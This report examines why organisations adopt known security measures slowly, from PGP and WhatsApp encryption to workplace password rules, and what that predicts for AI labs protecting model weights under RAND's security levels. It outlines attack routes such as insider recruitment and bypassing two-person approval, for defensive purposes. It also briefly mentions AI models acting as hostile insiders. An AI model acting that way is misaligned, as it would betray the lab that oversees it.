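# Why known security practices go unadopted, and what that predicts for AI labs

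## What must AI labs protect, and which protections are already known?

Information security is the work of keeping data and computer systems away from people who should not have them. Specialists have understood many of the basic protections for decades. They know how to encrypt a message so that the company carrying it cannot read it (end-to-end encryption), how to require a second proof of identity so that a stolen password is useless on its own (multi-factor authentication), and how to keep any single employee from accessing everything. Yet organisations have adopted these protections slowly and unevenly, and researchers have spent years studying why.

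AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A lab's most valuable possession is a set of files that rivals, criminals and foreign governments would like to have. Most of the ways to guard such files are already known, and how readily organizations adopted earlier protections gives some indication of whether the labs will use these.

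### Why one copy is enough

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The lab sets these during training by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), describes the problem of protecting them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and says the largest models' weights take up terabytes.

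A thief avoids that cost. RAND estimated at the time that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Besides the weights, the thief needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the layout the weights fit into, which their structure may reveal. The lab's monitoring, filters and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't affect a copy running elsewhere. The lab also can't take the copy back or cancel it the way a company can cancel a stolen password.

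None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published, because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

### Outsiders, insiders and people with the keys

An outside attacker starts with no access and has to break in, trick somebody or buy help. An ordinary insider already has a working account, a badge, colleagues who answer questions and some idea of where things are, but not permission to access the weights. A privileged insider, such as a researcher who experiments directly on the model, a server administrator or an engineer who maintains the access-control code, has that permission or can get it, and may be able to steal the weights by copying them, without breaking in.

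These positions overlap. An outsider using a researcher's stolen login appears on the system as that researcher, which is why RAND expects measures against insiders to help against outsiders too. Spies also recruit employees. RAND points out that a foreign intelligence service can hide its identity from the employee it approaches and fit its story to the employee's convictions. For example, it might tell someone who thinks AI is moving too fast about a scheme to slow it down. Much insider harm comes from mistakes and sloppy habits rather than malice.

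### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five levels of protection based on the kind of attacker each level should stop. Each attacker's budget is for one operation against one target.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can spend |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
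| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with significant access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built over decades |

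Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The levels don't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A lab could therefore meet SL2 in full and still lose its model to a disgruntled employee.

RAND based the levels on a list of 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine classes. Four classes are conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, abusing logins, breaking the system that controls access, and going around it. A fifth is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. RAND found real-world examples for the great majority of the vectors. Probably only a state could use some of them, and RAND gives two figures for how many, eight and about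 a dozen.

The experts also estimated how likely each attack was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. They gave the most capable attackers in the SL3 class a 60 to 80 percent chance of success at bribing or persuading an employee. These estimates are informed guesses, which RAND summarized as a "center of mass" rather than a strict average, and they are firmer at the lower security levels. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

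### How the main controls work

Most of the other protections depend on knowing where the weights are. At SL2, a lab keeps them on servers, never on laptops, and either prevents stray copies or searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make one.

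Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action before it happens. RAND applies it above all to changes in the code that guards the weights, since anyone who can quietly rewrite that code can give themselves access. The rule does little if an emergency override or another route to the same files bypasses it. An attacker who controls two employees' computers can also defeat it by proposing a change from one and approving it from the other, so SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours to give others time to notice.

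An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, and it works because model weights are big. In one RAND example, a researcher may extract one gigabyte a month, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years. RAND's example caps such accounts at fifty, which together could copy the model in 20 months. A thief may need less than the full file, because models still perform decently when compressed to four bits per weight, and a quarter of some models might be worth stealing. RAND therefore tells labs to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the time for fifty accounts to two months. A quota per person is therefore not enough without a cap on the total. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, at which rate even the smaller copy would take at least a decade. At SL4, hardware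 enforces the limit, for instance through cables that cannot carry more data, so an intruder who takes over the software cannot remove it.

Hardware security keys protect against stolen logins. A key is a small device that holds a secret and uses it to answer a challenge from the genuine site. If someone types a password and a texted code into a fake page, the attacker gets both, but a key's answer to the fake page won't work on the real one. SL1 accepts texted codes, while SL2 requires a hardware key for any action involving the weights, either every time or whenever about a minute has passed since the last check.

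A computer with an approved-software list runs only programs that reviewers have cleared in advance, whereas antivirus software blocks only those it recognises as harmful. Such lists are a nuisance for researchers. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because each relies on so much outside code.

Compartmentalization gives each person access only to what their task needs. At SL3, RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code against the weights under an egress limit, and at most 50 to work freely with the weights in a sealed room with no outside connection. Some experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others called such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

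Staff vetting and monitoring cover the people who remain. SL3 calls for background checks on every employee and thorough screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The lab logs what staff do, checks for unusual patterns, and tells staff about the monitoring to deter them from wrongdoing. It also trains them to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking protected information. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed troubling behaviour before the arrest.

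The last control, confidential computing, closes a gap in ordinary encryption. A computer can encrypt data on a disk or in transit, but it normally has to decrypt the data to calculate with it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing moves the calculation into an isolated part of the chip. The decryption key is generated there and never leaves, only code that auditors have approved and signed may run there, and the only output is the model's answer. Even the machine's administrator therefore sees only encrypted weights.

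### Which of these are ordinary, and which still need research

Most of the measures on the list are old. RAND's experts generally understood that many organisations outside AI already use much of the list, especially the measures at lower levels. Software companies commonly require a second engineer to approve a code change. The US military runs a reliability programme for people who handle nuclear weapons, and RAND uses it as the model for SL4 staff vetting. The firms that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most sensitive keys inside tamper-resistant modules.

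*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents its requirements as additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, with the catalogue's text printed alongside. The 2020 edition of that catalogue already includes two-person approval, lists of approved software that block everything else, tests of whether data can be smuggled out, personnel screening and insider threat programmes. US rules require organisations that handle classified information to run insider threat programmes. A control's inclusion in the catalogue shows that it is known and specified, but doesn't show that many companies use it.

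Egress limits fall in between. The parts are simple and available, but the experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over whether a tight cap would work without crippling legitimate research. The right cap for a given model is also unsettled, and the approach depends on dangerous models staying large.

Confidential computing is the main protection that still needs research. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next big step, but judged it unready for production in mid-2024. Chips had improved by 2026, but weaknesses remained. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's main processor, and that vendors do not claim their commercial designs can withstand physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also combine several individually approved operations into one that leaks data. For *AI Security Priorities*,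 Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module to hold the model weights ranked eighth. RAND had proposed such a module two years earlier, but knew of no working example.

A lab that wanted to reach SL3 could therefore start now with known methods. The lack of needed inventions would explain why a lab failed to reach SL5, but not why it failed to count the copies of its model weights or hand out hardware keys.

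### What the top level demands

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, is trying to change that with the *SL5 Standard*, whose first draft is dated March 2026. The task force draws on security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants any lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

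The buildings resemble those where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, shielded because equipment leaks information through stray radio signals. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The network has no outside connection. It contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", each confined to one site, where only tested and signed code may run. If a transfer out of an enclave exceeds the bandwidth cap, staff have to carry the data on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several sites.

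Such a system could not serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues intend it for a lab close to automating AI research, where using the model internally is worth more than selling access to it.

The hardware requirements extend to the chip itself. Each AI processor must prove its identity, block its host computer from sensitive memory, encrypt what it sends to neighbouring processors and resist tampering. These features must be designed in before manufacture, so a lab cannot add them to chips it has already bought and must persuade the chip maker to include them years ahead.

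Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, each with deeper vetting and closer monitoring than the one below. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not be there alone. Applicants fill in a form modeled on the US government's security-clearance form, but a company cannot search government records as an agency can. The document leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough against a foreign intelligence service.

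Construction, chip design and setting up a vetting operation each take years, and spending more money late does not shorten them much, so a lab that waits until it plainly needs SL5 will not have it in time. The draft deliberately covers only the items with long lead times. It leaves most of the ordinary controls, along with measures against AI models that might themselves act as hostile insiders, to later versions.

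### Research insights are harder to lock up

Labs' second secret is how they build their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines this as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but needs computers and engineers to use a stolen method. A thief who has both can apply the method to every later model.

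Weights are a large file in a known place, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are tiny. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call, which limits on data leaving the network would not prevent. The study lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including former employees and skilful questioning in conversation, and its experts worried most about this kind of human contact.

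The main remaining protection for insights is compartmentalization, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as the central principle. It means that fewer people know the whole and that it is written down in fewer places. This restricts how researchers talk, travel and share work every day. A lab can have machines enforce much of the rule for weights, but protecting insights depends far more on whether people follow it.

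### What counts as adoption

A company can announce or buy a control that protects nothing. A control counts as adopted only if it works today, it covers every copy, account and route that it should, and the company maintains it as software ages, staff change and exceptions accumulate.

All three matter because a thief needs only one way in. RAND warns that strength against one class of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights can undo an otherwise thorough defence. Lapses in upkeep also let attackers in. The SamSam ransomware spread between 2015 and 2018 through flaws that researchers had identified in 2010 to 2012. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years. That breach was also a failure of coverage, because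 the company's defences did not extend to the employee's computer.

The first part is the easiest for outsiders to see and for a lab to advertise. A lab could truthfully say that two people must approve any copying of its model, even while its researchers use a debugging tool that reads the weights directly. RAND observed in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, gave this kind of direct access.

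## Why did end-to-end encryption stay rare for decades, and what spread it?

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypted email so that nobody between sender and recipient could read it. Thirty years later, email providers could still read almost everything their customers sent, while billions of people were sending end-to-end encrypted messages from their phones, most of them without having decided to. PGP and the phone messaging apps rest on the same cryptographic idea, so the strength of the protection can't explain why only the apps spread.

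### What PGP users had to do

With older forms of encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so two people have to share a secret before they can write to each other. PGP avoids this by giving each person a public key and a private key. Other people use the public key to encrypt messages to its owner, and only the private key, which the owner never shares, can decrypt them. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

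A new user first had to generate the key pair and choose a pass phrase to protect the private key. They then had to share their public key by email or through an online directory (a key server), and get the public key of everyone they wanted to write to. They also had to verify those keys, because an impostor could upload a key under someone else's name and read any mail encrypted with it that they intercepted. To help with this, PGP let people sign one another's keys, so a user might trust a stranger's key because a friend had vouched for it.

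The user had to finish this setup before they could encrypt a message with the recipient's public key and sign it with their own private key. The recipient had to do the same setup first. Both also had to back up their private keys, since losing one made old messages unreadable.

### The Johnny experiments

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar tested whether people could sign and encrypt email with PGP 5.0. They chose it because its buttons, icons and menus were good by the standards of ordinary software. The twelve participants were experienced email users with at least some college education, but none could describe the difference between public and private keys. Each played a member of a political campaign team and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. Participants had the manuals, and the tester, posing as the colleagues,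 replied when something went wrong.

Four of the twelve participants succeeded at the task. Three sent the secret unencrypted while trying to work out the program, and one of them seems to have believed that encryption was automatic. Seven encrypted the message only with their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't open it. Two of those seven eventually corrected the mistake after fairly explicit hints. Another participant generated key pairs for all five colleagues himself. Eight obtained the colleagues' real keys, but only three of them worried about whether to trust the keys, and none of the three used the program's trust labels.

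Most of these mistakes came from a wrong idea of how keys work, which a better button layout wouldn't correct. Whitten and Tygar concluded that security software needs a stricter standard of usability than other software, partly because nobody can take back a secret once it has gone out unprotected. They also pointed out that security is rarely a user's main goal. People want to send an email, so they put off learning about the protection or assume it is working.

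The software improved over the following years, but the results didn't improve much. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) describe a 2006 repeat of the test in which users still had trouble managing keys and couldn't tell whether PGP 9 had encrypted their messages, because it worked so unobtrusively. They ran their own test with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail, and recruited ten pairs of students who already knew each other. In the test, one student in each pair needed help with a tax return and had to send private details safely to the other.

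The one pair that succeeded took the full 45 minutes, and it was the only pair in which someone had previously learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs encrypted a message with the sender's own key, as Whitten and Tygar's participants had. One student sent his friend his private key and its password, which would have let the friend read anything encrypted to the student. Another said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

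### Easier tools and motivated users

These experiments measured whether people could encrypt when a researcher told them to. They couldn't show whether people would encrypt if it were easy.

*We're on the Same Page* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) came closer to testing that. In the same two weeks as the Mailvelope test, 25 pairs of students each tried three tools that handle keys automatically, and only one of the 75 attempts ran out of time. The difficulty people had had since 1999 was therefore fixable, although the fix weakened security, because none of the three tools protected users against a malicious email provider. But while three-quarters of the students wanted to be able to encrypt email, only a quarter wanted to do it often, and most were unsure when they would use it at all.

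Some people do learn PGP. In *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)*, Borradaile, Kretschmer and colleagues (2021) followed up US activists who had attended hands-on workshops that used a 20-step worksheet. More than 100 people took part, and all but one had sent an encrypted email by the end. The researchers analysed survey answers from 19 of them, 10 of whom were still using PGP between 6 and 40 months after the workshops.

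Ease of use still mattered in this group. Nine of the eleven who found the software fairly easy had kept using it, compared with one of the eight who didn't. Danger didn't have the effect the researchers expected. Six of the thirteen whose activism could cost them a job or bring criminal charges still used PGP, compared with four of the six at lower risk. The sample is tiny, and people who had given up on PGP may have been less likely to answer the survey. Some of the high-risk activists had probably moved to Signal, a free encrypted messaging app that spread while the workshops were running. Even so, usability clearly explains only part of the problem.

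### Encrypting everything looked paranoid

Gaw, Felten and Fernandez-Kelly (2006), in *Secrecy, flagging, and paranoia*, studied an organisation with strong reasons to encrypt. Its staff planned surprise protests and risked arrest, and it had already dealt with infiltrators and confiscated laptops. Gaw (2009), in *Ideals and Reality*, describes the conversations with nine of its employees at length, using invented names for them.

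Woodward, a researcher, encrypted his sensitive messages and part of his hard drive but sent public information in plain text. Abe, a fundraiser, encrypted anything containing a credit card number, but estimated that encrypting everything would add an hour to his working day. It irritated him when a colleague encrypted a message just to propose a two o'clock meeting, because he took encryption as a sign that a message was important and had to type a pass phrase to read it. Sandra, who had helped write a staff manual, said she was "not paranoid enough to think the CIA is monitoring my e-mails". Jenny had used PGP while preparing a protest and remembered it as not that hard, but couldn't see why "normal people" would want it.

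They were deciding message by message, and each decision was sensible on its own. But if staff encrypt only their secrets, an eavesdropper who can't read the messages may still notice a burst of encrypted mail just before a protest. Encrypting routine messages too would hide the pattern, but each employee would bear the inconvenience for a benefit shared by the whole organisation. Of the people interviewed, only the technical support staff raised this argument, and they thought setting up PGP for about a hundred users was impractical.

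The interviews show that people who could have encrypted had reasons not to, though nine interviews are too few to show how common such attitudes are. They also suggest that some people would have encrypted if told to. Sandra said she would encrypt if the organisation made it a policy. Woodward had started encrypting because colleagues wouldn't send him the plans for a protest any other way, and the IT department set everything up for him.

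Outside an activist group, people may never get as far as considering whether encryption is worth the trouble. *Why Doesn't Jane Protect Her Privacy?* (Renaud, Volkamer and Renkema-Padmos, 2014) lists what has to happen before someone encrypts an email. The person must know that others could read it, care about that, realise that it can happen in transit or at the provider, see a need to act, know that encryption is the remedy, be capable of using it, and not get sidetracked. The researchers interviewed 21 people in Glasgow and surveyed a class of computer science students, and found evidence of people stopping at every point except basic awareness of privacy. The threats to email that participants named were mostly stolen passwords and infected attachments, which end-to-end encryption doesn't prevent. Making encryption software simpler helps only the people who already want to encrypt and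 can't.

### Nobody can encrypt alone

A private message also needs a recipient with compatible software. For *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in Britain, most of them ordinary users rather than likely surveillance targets. Participants complained about awkward apps but seldom gave one up for that reason. They needed apps that their contacts used. Each new secure app started with its own separate set of users, so launching a better one could divide people further.

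Most of the 60 participants also thought that no tool could keep out a powerful or knowledgeable attacker, so they saw little point in looking for a secure one. Many judged an app's security by how many users it had or how well its calls worked. They tended to discuss sensitive matters by voice call, using whatever app was available, because they considered calls safer than messages. None of them used PGP, however, so their patience with clumsy messaging apps is weak evidence about whether they would have put up with PGP.

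Usman, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Distrust of big tech and a desire for privacy*, make a stronger case that usability is no longer the main obstacle for email. They interviewed 25 users of Proton Mail, which looks much like Gmail and manages the keys automatically. The users had all heard of encrypted email and wanted more privacy, usually from large technology companies. But they all used Proton Mail mainly to send unencrypted email, because the people they wrote to were on other systems.

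Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022), in *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, measured how often people encrypted email when no researcher was asking them to. They analysed 27 years of email data from one large university, covering 37,089 users and 81.6 million messages. They counted messages protected with PGP or S/MIME, a rival standard that common programs such as Outlook already support. Only 5.46 percent of users had ever used either. These users had encrypted 0.06 percent of all emails, roughly 50,000, and signed 2.8 percent.

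Signed messages were thus more than forty times as common as encrypted ones. A sender can sign without any help, and a mail program can do it automatically, but encrypting requires a key from the recipient. That probably accounts for much of the gap. It can't be the only obstacle, because S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, the files that carry their public keys, still encrypted an average of just 3.36 percent of the messages they sent each other. Stransky and colleagues attribute part of this to the ongoing work of managing keys, since people who used several email programs encrypted less. The activists' habits suggest that people also skipped encryption because most messages didn't seem worth the effort.

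### How WhatsApp did it

In April 2016 WhatsApp, owned by Facebook (now Meta), finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users. According to Abu-Salma and colleagues, about a billion people received it through an app update that covered messages, voice calls and video. The app now handled nearly every task that PGP left to the user, and it looked almost the same as before.

| Task | With PGP | With WhatsApp |
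|---|---|---|
| Make keys | User generates a pair and chooses a pass phrase | App does it |
| Get the other person's key | User searches a key server or asks for it | App fetches it from WhatsApp's server |
| Verify that key | User relies on signatures from people they trust | User trusts the server, unless both people compare codes |
| Encrypt | User chooses to for each message | App always does it |
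| Prove who sent it | User signs the message | App does it |

WhatsApp gave up some security in key verification. A dishonest or hacked server could hand out a false key, and most people would never check. Bai (2019), in *User Perceptions of and Attitudes Toward Encrypted Communication*, asked 52 people in a laboratory to compare exchanging keys by hand with using a central directory. They recognised that exchanging keys by hand was more secure, but found the directory "good enough" for many everyday purposes.

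Persuasion had been much less effective. In 2014 and 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, published a scorecard that rated messaging tools on seven security properties to help people pick a safer one. Abu-Salma and colleagues showed it to their participants, who misunderstood four of the properties. The participants took the other three, which included publishing the code for anyone to inspect, as signs of weakness because they thought security depended on secrecy.

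WhatsApp didn't have to persuade its users to want encryption. According to Usman and colleagues, people mostly joined secure messaging apps because their contacts used them, and sometimes to avoid paying for international texts. WhatsApp users could message only one another, so one company controlled the software at both ends of every conversation.

No email provider can turn on encryption for everyone its customers write to. Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *SoK*, call email the most widespread and interoperable form of online communication, but say its security additions are neither widespread nor interoperable. A provider that encrypted everything would cut its customers off from people whose software couldn't decrypt it. It would also find it harder to filter spam and let people search their old mail.

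### What the switch left exposed

By the previous section's standard of adoption, WhatsApp's encryption covered messages on their way between phones but not all the saved copies. Many people backed up their chats to Apple's or Google's cloud storage, and those backups were not end-to-end encrypted. WhatsApp introduced encrypted backups in 2021 but made them optional, so each user has to find the setting and look after a password or key. Even then, a friend's ordinary backup of the same conversation can expose their messages.

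WhatsApp's servers also still handle metadata, the record of who contacts whom and when. That record alone could reveal that an organisation is planning a surprise protest.

The update also didn't teach people what they had received. The vast majority of people Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed didn't understand end-to-end encryption. Bai later gave 25 people a short tutorial. They learned a good deal about what encryption can and can't do, but some misunderstandings survived or appeared afterwards, including the idea that it protects against malware. Such gaps matter little while the app encrypts messages automatically, but they matter more when someone has to choose between two apps or decide whether to encrypt a backup.

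### Email and messaging in 2026

Ten years after WhatsApp's switch, end-to-end encryption is ordinary in personal messaging. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage apply it automatically, and in December 2023 Meta began making it the default for personal chats on Messenger. Telegram still applies it only when a user starts a "secret chat".

End-to-end encryption has spread far less in email. When Usman and colleagues wrote in 2023, Proton Mail claimed 70 million users and its competitor Tutanota claimed several million, while billions of people used standard email. Since 2025 Google has let some business customers send encrypted Gmail messages without handling keys themselves, but an administrator has to set this up and the sender has to select it.

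Work conversations have also moved from email to chat, which isn't necessarily more private. The commentary *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt* predicts that PGP and S/MIME will decline further as organisations use Slack and Microsoft Teams for internal messages. It says that Slack and Teams encrypt only the connection between the user and the server, so messages remain readable on the server. Slack controls its software as fully as WhatsApp does, so it could presumably adopt end-to-end encryption too. Central control lets a company make that change quickly, but only if the company wants to.

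### Who decides, who else must act, and who notices

With PGP, each user had to decide to encrypt, often again for every message. WhatsApp's management turned on end-to-end encryption for a billion people with a single decision. Encrypted web browsing spread in much the same way, since website operators and browser makers set it up without visitors having to do anything.

PGP was also useless to its first user until someone else installed it, and Proton Mail's customers still have this problem when they write to a Gmail address. WhatsApp solved the problem by updating everyone. Finally, encryption on WhatsApp took users no time and didn't interrupt them, whereas Abe had to stop and type a pass phrase to learn about a meeting.

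WhatsApp changed all of this at once, so we can't tell from its success how much each change contributed. The university data suggest that solving the coordination problem alone would not have been enough, because people who already had each other's certificates still sent nearly everything unencrypted. The old difficulty returns when protection depends on a setting each user has to find, as with WhatsApp's optional backups.

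An AI lab is in a better position than an email user because its management can decide for everyone on the company's network, and it can cap outgoing data or require hardware keys without waiting for other labs to do the same. But its staff would notice many of these controls. Unlike WhatsApp's users, a researcher who has to wait for a second person's approval, or who finds that an unapproved program won't run, has a reason to look for a way around the rule.

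## Why do staff work around security rules?

Unlike WhatsApp's encryption, most security rules at work take effort, such as changing a password, filling in a form or waiting for an approval. Researchers in usable security, who study how people use protective technology in practice, think this effort explains much of the rule-breaking in offices. On their account, employees weigh the effort of following a rule against the work their employer judges them on, and skip the rule when it takes too much effort.

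### Passwords nobody could remember

In the 1990s, security departments tended to regard staff as careless. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) examined how staff used passwords and drew on 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and 30 interviews there and at a company in the construction sector. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher.

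Employees blamed the rules for their workarounds. One wrote down their password because they had to choose a new one every month. Many people used numbered versions of one password (name1, name2, name3), but then mixed them up and had to write those down too.

The technology company required individual passwords so that it could trace who had done what, but teams that worked jointly shared theirs. One employee admitted using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong.

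Staff worked around the rules partly because of the effort involved and partly because they knew little about the threats. Security departments told them as little as possible, believing that secrecy made the system safer. One employee thought a stranger was unlikely to guess a password that was a wife's maiden name. At the construction company, where security was weak and staff could see the threats for themselves, people took exemplary care of their own passwords.

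### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policy. They found that people weigh the burdens and benefits they experience or expect from complying. Employees tolerate security demands up to a threshold, and beyond it they comply less.

If that is right, the effect of a new rule depends on what staff already put up with. A ten-second login prompt could be harmless in one office, but in another it could finally make people stop encrypting their laptops. A company can therefore become less secure by adding a sensible rule. Beautement and colleagues advise employers to treat staff effort as limited and use it where compliance matters most.

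Seventeen interviews can't show how big the budget is, or whether each person has a single one. The idea is more useful as a warning that small demands add up than as something a manager could measure.

### What staff do instead

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational. Forty-seven said that following security procedures slowed their main work, and 53 said that security measures had blocked it.

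When security measures got in the way, staff found other ways to get their work done. Thirteen people described using colleagues' accounts because getting their own access took so long. One newcomer to a team waited about four months for access and was about to leave by the time he got it. Twelve kept copies of files on their laptops because the connection to the company network was unreliable. When filters blocked documents from outside, one employee asked the sender to change the file extension, which he called "the first trick that was taught to me".

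Most of these people cared about security. All 118 understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they actively protected it. Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the private arrangements that such employees make when they can't work with the official ones. One man had no encrypted USB stick, so he moved files on an unencrypted one and then deleted them. He knew this wasn't perfect, but he was trying to limit the risk.

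Managers contributed to the problem. Many decided who on their team could access what, yet the three managers among the participants had received no security training. Employees mostly learned the rules from their manager or colleagues, so practice varied from team to team. Eight people felt that the company had ignored concerns they raised.

The participants were volunteers from one company, so the counts don't show how common such habits are elsewhere. They may well be too low even for that company, since the interviewers didn't press anyone to confess. The study also didn't measure whether the workarounds led to losses.

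### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, went further in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* and argued that people who reject security advice are often right to. He was writing about ordinary internet users. Following the advice takes all of them time every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. The people who write the advice don't lose that time themselves, so they give it no weight.

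Suppose an attack does harm H to each victim, and a piece of advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp. By his test, the advice is worth following only if its yearly burden on that person is less than Δp × H.

Herley applied this to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into revealing their passwords. About 0.37 percent of users fell victim each year, and he assumed that each lost ten hours clearing up, which averages 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so the advice would waste about 164 times as much time as the attacks, even if it stopped every one of them. At twice the minimum wage, the daily minute would cost 180 million American users $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' lost time. Stolen money hardly changed the result,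 because Herley put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks usually refunded the money.

Some of the advice also didn't address the threat. A strong password doesn't protect against a program that records keystrokes. Herley wanted experts to drop outdated instructions, rank the rest and take users' time into account. He ended with a note that he didn't mean people should ignore all advice.

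### When one lapse exposes everyone

The same arithmetic works for an employer. Suppose a company has 1,000 people whose time costs $100 an hour, and a rule takes each of them a minute on each of 230 working days. The rule uses about 3,800 hours a year, worth $383,000. If it prevented only phishing on the scale Herley described, it would save at most 37 hours, or $3,700.

But this assumes that each attack harms only its immediate victim. In a company, one person's mistake can let an attacker into systems that everyone depends on. Herley (2014) himself mentions such a case in *More is Not the Answer*: attackers compromised the master keys of the security company RSA after one employee clicked a malicious link. He also accepts that strict advice suits high-value assets, for which attackers will go to almost any lengths, but he objects to demanding the same care for a throwaway email account.

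If the daily minute protects an AI model that cost $200 million to train, and a theft would lose the lab roughly that much, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points. The true loss could be smaller, because the lab would still have its own copy, or far larger if the thief used the model to hurt people.

More time-consuming rules are harder to justify. A rule that took half an hour a day from all 1,000 people would cost $11.5 million a year, so it would have to cut the chance of theft by almost six percentage points to be worth it. If it applied only to the 50 people who work directly with the weights, it would cost $575,000 a year, and a cut of 0.3 points would be enough.

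These sums measure whether a rule is worthwhile for the company. The employee who follows it loses the minute, while the company bears nearly all of the loss from a theft, and any one person's shortcut is very unlikely to cause a theft. Herley's argument therefore still helps explain why staff skip rules that the company is right to have.

An employer can make a security rule compulsory, which Herley says is often impossible with the general public. The rule must still be clear enough to enforce. A company can require a hardware key at every login, but it can't enforce an instruction to avoid "suspicious links", because nobody can define them. Kirlappos and colleagues also point out that when most staff break a rule, there are too many people to discipline.

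### What people keep doing and what they drop

Most of this evidence concerns why people break rules. In *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection Practices*, Zou, Roundy and colleagues (2020) also asked which protections people keep using. They surveyed 902 American adults about 30 expert-recommended practices, asking each person about ten.

Almost everyone said they avoided links (95 percent) and attachments (93 percent) from unknown senders. Far fewer kept up practices that require a tool and repeated effort, such as using password managers and login codes. Across all 30 practices, people adopted these less than automatic protections or simple habits that need no tool. But among the security practices alone, the difference between habits and tools wasn't statistically significant. People probably also overreport the habits, since it is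 easy to forget clicking a link that looked genuine.

Fewer than a fifth of respondents had given up any particular practice. More often they made exceptions. For example, 29 percent used different passwords for different accounts only some of the time. People commonly saved a practice for sites they considered sensitive, found it too inconvenient to use every time, or trusted their own judgment about when to skip it.

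Thirteen percent had turned off even automatic software updates, many because they wanted to decide what to install and when, or because an update had broken something. Of the 15 people who explained why they had lifted a credit freeze, which restricts access to their credit report, 14 said the danger had passed.

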